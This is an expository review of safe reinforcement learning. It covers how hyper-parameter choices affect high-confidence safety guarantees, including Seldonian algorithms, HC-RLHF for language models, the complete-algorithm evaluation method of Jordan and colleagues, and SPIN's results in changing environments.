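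The held-out test is meant to prevent the same error within a single run. Thomas and colleagues explain that an algorithm that tests two policies on all of its data, and returns one if either passes, can have an error rate of 2α. A real search considers thousands of policies. With the data split, the algorithm runs the safety test on only one of them, but a user who keeps rerunning the algorithm brings the problem back.

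The paper's own repeated version also has this weakness, because its guarantee applies to each update separately. The paper limits the chance of any error over k updates to the smaller of 1 and 2α, which looks like a misprint for the smaller of 1 and kα. A clinic that updated weekly at α = 5% would have no guarantee covering all its updates together after 20 weeks.

The experiments used a variant that keeps its old test data after a change of policy, so that later tests have more data. But the outcome of the earlier test influenced which policy ran next, and therefore which data were collected and which candidate the search proposed. The test data are then no longer independent of the candidate. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the bias is small compared with the conservatism of the exact bound. The low error rates they measured are consistent with that, but the exact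 guarantee applies to this variant only until the first change of policy.

The simplest safe way to try several settings is to compare them on the training data alone and send a single candidate to the safety test, as the algorithm does with its mixing weight. The Seldonian Toolkit, a software library for algorithms of this kind, includes `seldonian.hyperparam_search.HyperparamSearch`, which automates a similar comparison by using resampled data to estimate how likely each setting is to return a solution. The comparison is safe as long as it doesn't use the data for the final test.

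Another way is the Bonferroni correction, which tests all k candidates, each with a tolerated failure probability of α/k, so that the total can't exceed α. For ten candidates at α = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality would need about 77% more test data to give the same margin, because ln(200) is 1.77 times ln(20). The increase is modest, but the user has to fix the number of candidates in advance. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes a general form of this approach, which evaluates all the candidate settings on one dataset and applies one testing procedure to certify a set of them. Ordinary adaptive tuning, in which early results determine what to try next, gives no such guarantee for the setting it selects.

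*SNPL* (2025), a method for improving a policy on several objectives, adds noise to the policy search so that the chosen policies depend only weakly on the data, and widens the confidence bounds to cover the remaining dependence. This introduces new hyper-parameters. The guarantee, which holds only in the limit of large samples, requires one of them, B, to be above a threshold. A larger B makes the search noisier, so the paper advises users to make it as small as the guarantee allows. A user who sets B too low loses the guarantee, which can't happen with a hyper-parameter that affects only the search.

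Choices within the safety test can weaken the guarantee in a similar way. A user who computes all three bounds and accepts the candidate if it passes any of them is running three tests, which gives an unsafe candidate more chances to pass. The bounds also assume that the future resembles the recorded past. When it doesn't, the test needs a forecast. Unlike the truncation value c, forecasting choices such as the number of terms in Chandak and colleagues' curve have to be right for the guarantee to hold.

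### Making safety the designer's job

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the idea from reinforcement learning to machine learning in general. They called the framework Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The designer looks for an algorithm a that performs well subject to

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − α

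where D is the data and g measures undesirable behaviour, with positive values counting as unacceptable. The user defines g and chooses α. For the 2015 algorithm, g would be ρ_min minus the policy's expected return. But g can also measure something that the main objective leaves out, such as the difference in a model's errors between men and women.

The constraint applies to the algorithm and not to any particular solution, so the designer has to make sure it holds before the user has any data. Usually, the user adds a penalty for bad behaviour to the objective and has to guess its weight. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues want to move this burden from the user, who may be a doctor, to the designer, who should know some statistics. They distinguish Seldonian algorithms, which use exact bounds, from quasi-Seldonian ones, which rely on reasonable but false assumptions such as normality. They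 concede that users may not know what those assumptions are, and they ask designers to state them.

One of their examples deals directly with a hyper-parameter. They built a regression algorithm that predicts students' grades and must keep the difference in average error between men and women below a limit. One version also has a penalty weight λ on that difference. In an ordinary penalised method, too small a λ can produce a model that breaks the limit. Here the model still has to pass a held-out test, so the risk from a badly chosen λ largely disappears. (The test uses Student's t-test, so the protection is approximate.)

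In a related experiment on classification, the researchers ran two competing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, at several hyper-parameter settings each and plotted each setting separately. Across 250 trials, each competitor produced unfair results under at least one of five definitions of fairness, while the Seldonian algorithms reliably stayed within the limit. Showing the competitors at several settings makes it harder to object that the researchers tuned them badly.

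They also simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, with g measuring the increase in low blood sugar. Although its reward penalized low blood sugar, the comparison algorithm often proposed policies that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. The comparison algorithm was close to the Seldonian one without its safety constraint, so the experiment shows what the constraint adds, but not that the penalty would fail at every weight.

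With too little data, a Seldonian algorithm may often return no solution. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate a model that someone else has already trained.

### A safety test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give responses that people prefer. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, learns one model that scores helpfulness and another, the cost model, that scores harmfulness. It then trains the language model to be helpful while keeping the average cost below a limit, and checks that average on held-out prompts with a t-test. If the upper confidence bound on the average cost is above the limit, it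 returns no solution.

The method still has hyper-parameters. To make the trained model likelier to pass the final test, the search adds a safety margin to the estimated cost, which makes its limit stricter than the test's. Two scaling coefficients set the size of the margin. Chittepu and colleagues chose 4 and 2 because these values balanced safety and helpfulness well in their experiments, and took most other values from an earlier method called Safe RLHF. By the data-splitting argument, poor coefficients should lead to less helpful models or more failed tests, but not to more unsafe models. This holds only if the choice of coefficients didn't depend on the final test's data.

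With α = 10%, the method returned no unsafe model in 30 trials. If the trials were independent, this would rule out a failure rate above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the claim. But the trials used resampled versions of the same data, so the evidence is weaker. In a separate comparison at five cost limits, Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest and HC-RLHF exceeded none. Each method had only one trial at each limit. Both experiments defined safety as a low average score from the learned cost model, so harm that the cost model doesn't detect would not count. The guarantee also holds only if users' prompts resemble those in the test.

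All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and all 30 were safe. The trials show that the search works well with coefficients of 4 and 2, but they provide almost no evidence about the test, because it never had an unsafe model to reject. Drawing the coefficients from a range that includes zero would be more informative, because the search would probably propose some unsafe models and the test would have to reject them.

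## Evaluating an algorithm together with the way its settings are chosen

Before a researcher can draw hyper-parameters from a range, somebody has to write the range down, and the results then describe the algorithm and the range together. Jordan, Cohen and Thomas built an evaluation method on this idea in their 2018 workshop paper. A score, they point out, depends on the hyper-parameters, the random seed, the training data and the test data. In their method, every trial varies all four:

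1. Draw a random seed.
2. Draw a setting from the algorithm's setting distribution.
3. Draw the training and test data.
4. Run the algorithm and record its score.

Repeating the trial many times gives a distribution of scores, which they recommend plotting as a curve. For each possible score, the curve shows the share of trials that scored at or below it.

*Distributed Evaluations* (Cohen, Jordan and Croft, 2018), a short paper on neural networks for text retrieval, made an earlier and more cautious proposal to vary the seed, and to vary the hyper-parameters only slightly around the chosen setting. This shows whether a result is fragile, but the user still has to find roughly the right setting first.

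The 2018 workshop method allows tuning. Jordan, Cohen and Thomas ran it in two ways on a set of classification problems, with 2,000 trials each. In the first version, each trial used a single randomly drawn setting. In the second, each trial drew 50 settings, picked the best by cross-validation on the training data, and scored only that one on the test data. The second version represents a user who will try 50 settings, and its distribution of scores includes the randomness of the search. They consider the first version especially relevant to reinforcement learning, where the agent's performance often counts from the first episode, before anyone can tune the settings.

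### What tune-and-report leaves out

Two years later, Jordan and colleagues turned the idea into a full procedure. They wanted to know which algorithms do well across many environments (simulated tasks) with little or no tuning for each one. They argue that tune-and-report can't show this, and illustrate the problem with an algorithm that lists every parameter of its policy as a hyper-parameter. For insulin dosing, such an algorithm would take CF and CR as inputs and return them unchanged, without learning anything. But if a researcher tunes CF and CR in a simulator until the glucose levels look good, then runs 100 fresh trials, the algorithm gets an excellent score with a narrow confidence interval. All of the learning happened during tuning, which the final score doesn't account for.

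Nobody would publish that algorithm, but ordinary tuning does the same thing to a smaller degree. Finding a good learning rate or exploration rate requires learning something about the task, such as how large the policy updates can be, and a user with a new task has to learn this again. Jordan and colleagues add that tune-and-report gives researchers little reason to make an algorithm easier to use if doing so doesn't raise its best score.

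They also object that the confidence interval ignores the hyper-parameter search, even though a second team repeating the search might choose different settings. They cite work on image-generating models and language models in which further tuning removed the newer methods' apparent advantage over older ones.

Running more seeds doesn't help with this. Jordan's doctoral dissertation, *Rigorous Experimentation for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), includes a typical learning-curve plot in which Q-learning beats Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, at balancing a pole on a cart. The plot uses 1,000 trials per algorithm, far more than most papers, but Jordan chose the hyper-parameters so that Q-learning would win. With randomly drawn settings, the 2020 experiment found almost no difference between the basic versions of the two algorithms on this task, with an average return of 291 for Q-learning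 and 287 for Sarsa.

Dabney (2014), in *Adaptive Step-Sizes for Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a procedure that deals with both objections. As Jordan and colleagues describe it, the researcher tunes the algorithm and takes a weighted average of the results from all rounds of tuning, so an algorithm that needs long tuning scores lower. The researcher then repeats this process many times so that the confidence interval accounts for luck in the search. With 50 rounds and 1,000 repetitions, this takes 50,000 runs and yields 1,000 independent results.

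Jordan and colleagues rejected Dabney's procedure because it takes too much computation. They also pointed out that it doesn't cover cases where tuning is impossible or dangerous, and that with only one round it is unclear which setting to use. This second objection is stronger for safe reinforcement learning. The amount of computation is a practical problem, but the procedure still measures the right thing for a user who will tune for 50 rounds, while 50 separate runs at random settings do not.

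### Complete algorithms

Jordan and colleagues propose evaluating only complete algorithms. An algorithm is complete on an environment if it requires only basic information about that environment as input, such as the number of actions and the number of state features. It may accept other knowledge about the problem, but it must be able to run without that knowledge.

The simplest way to complete an existing algorithm is to specify a distribution over settings and have the algorithm draw one at the start of each run. An algorithm can also adapt a hyper-parameter while it learns. *Adaptive Step-Size for Online Temporal Difference Learning*, by Dabney and Barto, does this for the step size, which controls how far each new observation moves the agent's estimates. If the step size is too large, the estimates can grow without limit. Dabney and Barto derived an upper bound on the step size that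 prevents this for one common type of learning, and used it to set the step size during the run.

A complete algorithm can even contain a tuning program. The tuning then has to fit within the run's fixed budget, and nothing found in one trial may carry over to the next. In the 2020 paper, an algorithm's score on a task is its average return over the whole run, so bad settings tried along the way lower the score. If the task were treating a patient, the score would include the effects of bad doses given during the search.

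### Comparing scores from different tasks

An average return of 400 may be good on one task and poor on another, so a comparison across tasks needs a common scale. Jordan and colleagues use performance percentiles, where a score's percentile is the share of a reference algorithm's trials that scored no higher.

Suppose that ten trials of the reference algorithm score 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 60, 94, 95, 97 and 98. Half of them failed, and most of the rest came close to 100. Another algorithm scores 10, 70 and 96 in three trials. Measured against the reference trials, these scores have percentiles of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.63. Moving from 10 to 70 adds only 0.1 because one reference trial scored in that range, while moving from 70 to 96 adds 0.2 because two did. The percentile therefore measures how lucky the reference algorithm would have to be to reach a given score.

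The mean percentile is the probability that a random trial of one algorithm beats a random trial of the other, counting ties as wins, as Jordan and several co-authors explain in a later paper. In the example, this probability is 63%. But the 2020 paper criticises an older method based on the same probability for ignoring the size of the difference. An algorithm that always scores 1.00 gets a perfect mark against one that always scores 0.99. The criticism also applies to the mean percentile, and it is serious for safety because a slight failure can count the same as a catastrophe. In the example, scores of 1 and minus one million both have a percentile of zero.

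The environments also need weights. If a benchmark contains eight variants of one maze and a single driving task, an equal weighting mostly measures performance in mazes. Jordan and colleagues take the weights from a game between two players. One player picks an algorithm and wants a high percentile, while the other picks an environment and a reference algorithm and wants a low one. The weights come from how often the second player makes each choice at equilibrium. This makes it hard for an algorithm to win just because the selection of tasks favors it. It also makes every score depend on which other algorithms are included.

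### What the experiment found

The 2020 experiment compared 11 algorithms on 15 environments. Nine were versions of Sarsa, Q-learning and Actor-Critic, which learns a policy and an estimate of its value together. Each of the three had a basic version, a version that scales the step size by the number of parameters, and a version with Dabney's adaptive step-size method, Parl2. The other two were PPO and NAC-TD, a variant of Actor-Critic with three separate step sizes. The environments were four small grids, four chains of states, and seven classic control problems such as mountain car. Each algorithm had 10,000 trials on each environment, for a total of 1.65 million, each with a new random hyper-parameter setting. The researchers also slightly altered the environment's behaviour for every trial, so that an algorithm couldn't do well by fitting one version of a task.

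All the algorithms did nearly as well as possible at the top of their distributions, but they differed in how often they did well and how often they diverged. A comparison of tuned results would not have shown most of these differences. The table gives the overall score and two of the individual results for six algorithms; higher is better in every column.

| Algorithm | Overall score (95% interval) | Average return, cart-pole | Average return, mountain car |
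|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa, adaptive step size | 0.462 (0.390 to 0.554) | 469 | −843 |
| Q-learning, adaptive step size | 0.437 (0.378 to 0.563) | 450 | −1,269 |
| Actor-Critic, adaptive step size | 0.158 (0.077 to 0.313) | 390 | −792 |
| Sarsa, scaled step size | 0.093 (0.034 to 0.228) | 348 | −1,024 |
| Sarsa, basic | 0.083 (0.029 to 0.202) | 287 | −2,769 |
| PPO | 0.051 (0.017 to 0.175) | 276 | −3,026 |

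Jordan and colleagues claim with 95% confidence that the top two algorithms beat the other nine. They can't rank those nine, even with 10,000 trials for each pair of algorithm and environment. NAC-TD came second to last, with a score of 0.052, although in theory its updates point in a better direction than Actor-Critic's. Jordan and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of a known way to set its three step sizes.

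The overall score needs careful interpretation. Sarsa with adaptive step sizes has nine times PPO's score, but its average return on cart-pole is only 1.7 times PPO's. Q-learning with adaptive step sizes comes second overall, but it has the worst average return of all 11 algorithms on two of the four versions of pinball, a task in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles.

The choice of scale also affects the ranking. *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) compared eight of these algorithms on 14 of the environments, scoring them once with percentiles and once with ratios of average performance. Switching from percentiles to ratios moved Q-learning with adaptive step sizes from second to last and Actor-Critic with scaled step sizes from fifth to first. Sarsa with adaptive step sizes was first or second on both scales, so its high rank is much better supported than Q-learning's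 second place.

### How many trials a comparison needs

The intervals in the table come from a method that Jordan and colleagues proved valid for any distribution of scores within known limits. Like the exact bound in high-confidence policy improvement, it needs a lot of data, so they compared it with two alternatives based on Student's t-distribution and the bootstrap. They repeated a smaller evaluation of four algorithms in nine environments 1,000 times at each sample size and counted how often at least one interval missed the true value. With a valid method, this should happen in at most 5% of repetitions.

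| Trials per algorithm and environment | Proven method | t-distribution | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 11.2% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 5.7% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.3% | 6.9% |

A method can avoid mistakes by producing intervals too wide to be of any use. With 1,000 trials, the proven method detected no differences between algorithms, and the t-distribution detected 34% of the pairwise differences. With 10,000 trials, they detected 33% and 83%. The bootstrap reached 74% with only 100 trials, but its intervals were wrong too often. Jordan and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 10,000 trials and the t-distribution. (A programming error had made the adaptive step sizes ten times too small in this test. As a result, two of the four algorithms were almost identical, and 83%, or five pairs out of six, was the most that any method could be expected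 to detect.)

The recommendation is realistic for small tasks and fast code. In the 2018 workshop paper, Jordan, Cohen and Thomas ran two algorithms for 12 hours each on 1,000 processors. Their own C++ version of Actor-Critic completed about three million trials. PPO, from a public Python library, completed 17,415, or about one per 40 minutes of processor time. At that speed, 10,000 trials of PPO on one task would take almost 7,000 processor-hours.

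Both papers reply that researchers already run many trials when they tune, then throw most of the results away. Researchers can reuse these results as they are if the tuning draws settings at random from the stated distribution. But most tuning programs concentrate on promising regions as they go, so their trials contain too many good settings, and a plain average would be too favourable.

### Three objections

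The averages depend heavily on the ranges, which the evaluators usually choose themselves. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges reflect their own experience with these algorithms and environments, "should not be considered optimal", and could easily be improved. But the ranges are public, so a critic can check whether they favour one algorithm.

Experimenters can choose very different ranges for PPO's learning rate. In 2018, Jordan, Cohen and Thomas drew the learning rate from between 0.00001 and 0.01 for a pendulum task. In 2020, the range for control problems was 0.000001 to 0.001. Both experiments sampled log-uniformly, so about a third of the 2020 draws fell below the 2018 minimum. The tasks were different and either range may be reasonable, but PPO's score of 0.051 is for PPO with the 2020 range.

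A second objection is that the tasks are small and the agents simple. On the control problems, the agents used linear functions of fixed features instead of neural networks, and on most tasks they had only 100 episodes to learn. PPO is mainly popular for long training runs with neural networks, so its low score is weak evidence about how it would do there. Jordan and colleagues answer that small tasks finish quickly and still reveal how algorithms behave. They also note that none of the 11 algorithms could reliably solve every task, even though the tasks were easy. If an algorithm often fails on a five-by-five grid when the user has to guess its settings, there is reason to worry about using it on harder problems, though a good result on the grid would not show that it is safe to use on them.

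The third objection is that skilled users don't draw settings at random. They know which values go together, and they start from values that worked before. Jordan and colleagues reply that a poor random draw only shows that nobody yet knows how to set the algorithm automatically. Anyone who does know can write that knowledge into the algorithm's definition, and the score will improve. Jordan and colleagues would count a better definition as a research contribution.

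An experienced user knows to take smaller steps when a model has many features. The scaled version of Sarsa turns this rule of thumb into a formula for the step size and is otherwise the same algorithm. On mountain car, the formula raised the average return from −2,769 to −1,024, closing about nine-tenths of the gap between plain Sarsa and the version with adaptive step sizes. On cart-pole, it closed about a third of that gap.

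The same example shows that the reply is too strong. The basic version did badly on mountain car even though its evaluators knew the scaling rule and were testing it in the same experiment. A bad average therefore shows that the stated distribution lacks some useful knowledge, but that knowledge may well exist elsewhere, perhaps in another paper or among a few specialists. Some of it may be hard to write down, such as what an expert notices in the first minutes of a run.

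A hospital without access to such specialists has only the written instructions, though, and the average shows what to expect from following them. But the 2020 experiment measured returns, not safety violations, so it doesn't show how often a badly set algorithm would do harm. Chandak and colleagues used the same kind of random draws to test a safety guarantee.

### The authors' later position

In 2020, Jordan and colleagues required an evaluation procedure to have four properties, one of which was computational tractability. By 2024, Jordan, Thomas and three new co-authors had concluded that rigorous benchmarking often takes too much computation to be practical. They kept the idea of complete algorithms, renamed them "fully-specified" algorithms, and reused the 2020 definitions, but they gave up the hope that ranking such algorithms could be the main source of evidence.

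To measure how many runs a reliable evaluation needs, they ran each pair of algorithm and environment about 334,000 times and treated the results as the truth. They then drew small samples from these results, treating each sample as a separate study. They concluded that bootstrap intervals are not reliable with fewer than about 100 seeds per pair, and that finding the best algorithm can take 1,000 or more unless one algorithm is clearly ahead in every environment. Highly cited papers often use between one and five. The game-based weights increase the number of runs needed because they widen the intervals. With 100 seeds, the average interval was 0.183 wide, compared with 0.150 when every environment and reference algorithm had equal weight.

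Jordan, White and colleagues want researchers to do more scientific testing, by which they mean controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. In their survey of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from a leading 2022 conference, 131 contained benchmarks and 51 contained scientific tests. Jordan had already argued in the 2023 dissertation that such tests should come first, with a case study of why one family of algorithms is so sensitive to its step size. In the slides for the talk *Scientific Experimentation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jordan lists the failure to account for hyper-parameter selection among the known faults of experiments in the field, and attributes all of them to benchmarking.

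One of the 2024 experiments shows what a scientific test can add to a benchmark. An agent in a simple maze could reach a reward of 5 in ten steps or a reward of 10 in 17 steps. It also received a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, and the researchers varied the weight on this bonus from 0 to 5. With a weight of 5, the agent practically ignored the real rewards until the bonus had faded. When the weight was too low, it tended to keep going to the nearer, smaller reward. The right weight therefore depends on the size of the rewards in the task. A benchmark would have shown only whether one particular weight, or one way of choosing it, worked.

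A complete definition needs this sort of knowledge, so the two approaches fit together despite the change of emphasis. A developer can use a test of this kind to learn how to replace a wide range with a formula, then run an evaluation with random settings to check whether the formula works for people who simply follow it.

Researchers also need so many trials mainly when they rank many algorithms across many tasks. The 2020 paper already advised them to reduce the number of trials by asking a narrower question. For example, 1,000 trials can be enough to test whether one algorithm's average violation rate on one task is below 5%.

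## Safe policy improvement in changing environments: averaging over 1,000 settings

Chandak and colleagues used random settings to test whether an algorithm meant to keep its violation rate at or below 5% does so for users who can't tune it. The algorithm, Safe Policy Improvement for Non-stationary settings (SPIN), is the one whose forecasting curve and entropy weight were used as examples earlier. It is designed for environments that change over time, whereas high-confidence policy improvement assumes that the environment stays the same. SPIN keeps that method's candidate search and held-out safety test, but applies both to forecasts.

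### Safety in future episodes

A patient's insulin sensitivity varies, so a policy that would have beaten the doctor's prescription last month may do worse next month. SPIN's requirement therefore concerns the future. If k is the last finished episode, the policy has to be safe δ episodes later:

Pr( ρ(alg(D), k + δ) ≥ ρ(π_safe, k + δ) ) ≥ 1 − α

The algorithm has to forecast the returns of both policies, because the safe policy's performance drifts too. The comparison is also relative, so if the doctor's prescription becomes dangerous as the patient changes, a new policy only has to do no worse than the prescription would by then.

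If the environment can change arbitrarily, old data reveal nothing about next month, and the only safe choice is to keep the old policy. Researchers usually rule this out by limiting how much the environment can change between episodes. Chandak and colleagues proved that such limits may not help much. Suppose that, for any state and action, the probabilities of the next states change by at most ε_P in total and the expected reward by at most ε_R. A policy's expected return can then change between consecutive episodes by no more than

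γ × R_max × ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ)

where R_max is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε_P = 0.01, the first term is 99, although returns can only lie between −100 and 100.

Such large swings can happen, but the paper's example of a case that reaches this limit doesn't show this, because it has γ = 0, which removes the first term. In an invented example, a policy earns 1 per step until the patient enters a bad state, and −1 per step forever after. If the chance of entering that state rises from zero to 0.5% per step, ε_P is 0.01 and the expected return falls from 100 to about 34.

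SPIN instead assumes that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve over time, with independent noise around it. This excludes sudden jumps, such as when a robot loses a sensor. The environment must also change independently of the agent's actions, so the assumption would fail if the insulin doses altered the patient's sensitivity. In a blog post on the paper, Chandak and colleagues say it is an open question what smooth performance implies about the environment.

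### From recorded days to a forecast

SPIN repeats the following cycle.

1. It runs the current policy for δ episodes and divides the new data between a growing training set and a growing test set.
2. For a possible new policy, it estimates the return that the policy would have earned in each past training episode.
3. It fits a curve to these estimates and extends the curve over the next δ episodes.
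4. It computes a lower confidence bound on the average forecast for those episodes, then adjusts the policy to raise this bound plus the entropy bonus. After a set number of adjustments, the result is the candidate.
5. It runs the safety test on the test set. If the candidate passes, it runs for the next δ episodes. Otherwise the safe policy does.

Step 2 uses a form of importance sampling that weights each reward only by the probability ratios of the decisions made up to that point, because later decisions can't have affected it.

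The curve in step 3 is the sum of a constant and sine and cosine waves (a Fourier basis). Ordinary least-squares regression sets the height of each wave. Adding waves lets the curve follow a more complicated trend, but it also means estimating more heights from the same data. With only the constant, the curve is a horizontal line at the average of past performance, which is the estimate used by methods that assume nothing changes.

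Fitting a horizontal line to past performance can hide a decline. Suppose a candidate's advantage over the safe policy has fallen steadily from +4 to −1 over a year. Its average advantage is +1.5, so the horizontal line, which assumes no change, would forecast an improvement, while a curve that follows the trend would forecast a loss.

### Flipping the signs of the errors

The safety test requires an estimate of how far the forecast could be off. There is only one patient, and each day is observed once, so SPIN can't make forecasts for many similar patients and look at the spread. Instead it uses the wild bootstrap, a technique from econometrics that creates artificial histories from the single real one.

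Suppose the estimated returns for four past episodes are 3, 5, 4 and 8, and the curve is a horizontal line at their average of 5. The errors around the line are −2, 0, −1 and +3. The wild bootstrap flips the sign of each error with probability one half. If only the first and last signs flip, the errors become +2, 0, −1 and −3. Adding them back to the line gives an artificial history of 7, 5, 4 and 2, and refitting the line gives a forecast of 4.5 instead of 5.

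Repeating the coin tosses can give different artificial forecasts, with up to 2^k combinations of signs for k episodes. SPIN's safety test draws 500 combinations. For each one, it subtracts the original forecast from the artificial forecast and divides the difference by the standard error computed from that artificial history. For example, if 97.5% of these ratios are below 2.3, the lower bound is the original forecast minus 2.3 times the original forecast's standard error. The upper bound for the safe policy is calculated in the same way, using the 2.5th percentile of its ratios. With α = 5%, each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong.

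Flipping signs at random keeps the size of each error with its own episode, which matters because importance sampling is much noisier for some episodes than for others, depending on which policy collected the data. A more common bootstrap shuffles the errors among the episodes, which makes sense only if all the episodes are equally noisy. Another resamples whole blocks of consecutive episodes, which assumes that the environment stays the same. But random sign flips make every artificial error symmetric, so they lose the heavy skew that importance sampling errors often have.

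Chandak and colleagues proved that the interval's probability of containing the true future performance approaches 1 − α as the number of episodes grows, if the chosen waves can match the true trend. The proof gives no guarantee for a limited number of episodes or too few waves. SPIN would therefore count as quasi-Seldonian in the terms of Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, and experiments across settings matter more for it than for a method with an exact bound.

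### The sweep

Chandak and colleagues averaged over all their settings because users often can't find the best one in practice. Another reason was that the best result shows what an algorithm can achieve, not what it is likely to achieve, as Jordan, Cohen and Thomas warned in their 2018 workshop paper.

Four of SPIN's five authors, all except Jordan, had written *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) a few months earlier. That paper introduced the forecasting method that SPIN builds on, without a safety guarantee, and also tested it on a recommender system and on diabetes treatment. It gave each algorithm's best result from 2,000 settings instead of averaging over them, although it also reported that the method was sensitive to the entropy weight.

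The SPIN experiments used two simulated environments. In the recommender system, a user's interest in each product rises and falls seasonally, and the safe policy recommends products in proportion to how rewarding they were at the start. In the diabetes simulator, the patient's body shifts back and forth between two known configurations, and the safe policy uses values of CF and CR that suit the patient at the start. The experiments ran each environment at four speeds of change, from 0 (no change) to 3 (the fastest).

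The comparison algorithm, called the stationary method below, was high-confidence policy improvement, which computes its bounds on average past performance. The table lists what varied and what stayed fixed.

| Hyper-parameter | Values | Used by | Enters the safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes between updates, δ | 2, 4, 6 or 8 | Both | Yes |
| Gradient steps per search | 2 or 5 times δ | Both | No |
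| Entropy weight, λ | Log-uniform: 0.00005 to 1 (recommender), 0.01 to 1 (diabetes) | Both | No |
| Basis size, d | 2, 3, 4 or 5 | SPIN | Yes |
| Tolerated failure probability, α | 0.05 | Both | Yes |
| Learning rate of the search | 0.1 | Both | No |
| Bootstrap samples in the search | 200 | Both | No |
| Bootstrap samples in the safety test | 500 | Both | Yes |

Of the four hyper-parameters that varied, the safety test depends only on the basis size and the update interval. It depends on the update interval because a longer interval requires forecasting further into the future.

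Chandak and colleagues drew 1,000 hyper-parameter settings for each algorithm at each speed in each environment, or 16,000 in all. They ran 10 trials per setting for the recommender system (80,000 trials) and one per setting for diabetes (8,000 trials).

A thousand settings is plenty for so few hyper-parameters. SPIN's update interval, gradient steps and basis size allow only 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations, so each should come up about 31 times, with a different entropy weight each time. The fixed learning rate is a bigger limitation than the number of settings, because the averages can't show what would happen at a rate of 0.01 or 1.

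### Results for the recommender system

In the recommender experiments, the violation rate is how often an unsafe policy was running, averaged over the whole sweep. All figures are percentages.

| Algorithm | Data for testing | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 50 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| SPIN | 25 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| SPIN | 75 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
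| SPIN, searching for the highest mean | 50 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Stationary method | 50 | 0.0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| Forecasts but no safety test | 0 | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

The corresponding improvements over the safe policy, on the paper's normalised scale, are:

| Algorithm | Data for testing | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 50 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
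| SPIN | 25 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| SPIN | 75 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| SPIN, searching for the highest mean | 50 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Stationary method | 50 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Forecasts but no safety test | 0 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

When the environment doesn't change, the stationary method is as safe as SPIN and improves more, by 0.85 compared with 0.62, because SPIN allows for a trend that isn't there. When the environment changes at all, SPIN improves more than twice as much as the stationary method and violates the safety constraint far less often.

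The average improvement at speed 3 is almost the same without the safety test (0.19) as with it (0.18). But without the test, an unsafe policy is running 38.6% of the time, which average returns alone would not show.

The fourth version of SPIN in the tables searches for the policy with the highest expected forecast instead of the highest lower bound, which is the default. Although this changes the search substantially, the violation rate changes by at most half a percentage point, as one would hope if the safety test is what prevents violations. The default search doesn't seem worth its extra complexity in this environment, since improvement is equal or slightly better without it.

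Chandak and colleagues added these comparisons after a reviewer for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, complained that it was hard to tell which part of the algorithm was responsible for the gains. None of the four reviews discusses the decision to average over settings.

### Why slow change was more dangerous

The stationary method's violation rate jumps to 19.8% at speed 1, then falls to 11.9% at speed 3, even though its assumption of no change might be expected to do the most harm when change is fastest.

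Chandak and colleagues explain this by the width of the confidence intervals. When rewards fluctuate quickly, past performance looks noisy, so the intervals are wide, fewer candidates pass the safety test, and the method falls back on the safe policy more often. Slow change produces less noise, so the intervals are narrow but based on an out-of-date average. Improvement falls from 0.12 to 0.07 as the method becomes safer, which fits this explanation. A table of how often each algorithm replaced the safe policy would have shown whether it is correct.

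The authors conclude that slow changes can be more deceptive than fast ones. This can't hold at every speed, since the rate is zero at speed 0. The rate must peak somewhere between no change and the fastest change, but four speeds are too few to show where. Still, the result is a useful warning to anyone who would use the stationary method because their patients change slowly.

### Does SPIN meet its own limit?

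SPIN's average is above 5% at speeds 2 and 3. The table has no error bars, but the standard error can be bounded. At speed 3, the mean is 6.6% over 1,000 independently drawn settings, so the standard error can't exceed about 0.8 percentage points, and it reaches that only if every setting is either always safe or always unsafe. The excess of 1.6 points over 5% is therefore at least two standard errors, and probably more, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

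If so, at least one setting exceeds the limit. This doesn't contradict the proof, which requires a correct curve and an unlimited number of episodes, but a user who picks a setting at random from these ranges can't rely on the promised 5%. Chandak and colleagues describe SPIN's rate as near the 5% target. That is fair compared with the stationary method's 11.9% to 19.8%, but being near the target wouldn't be enough for a doctor who chose α = 5% as a firm limit.

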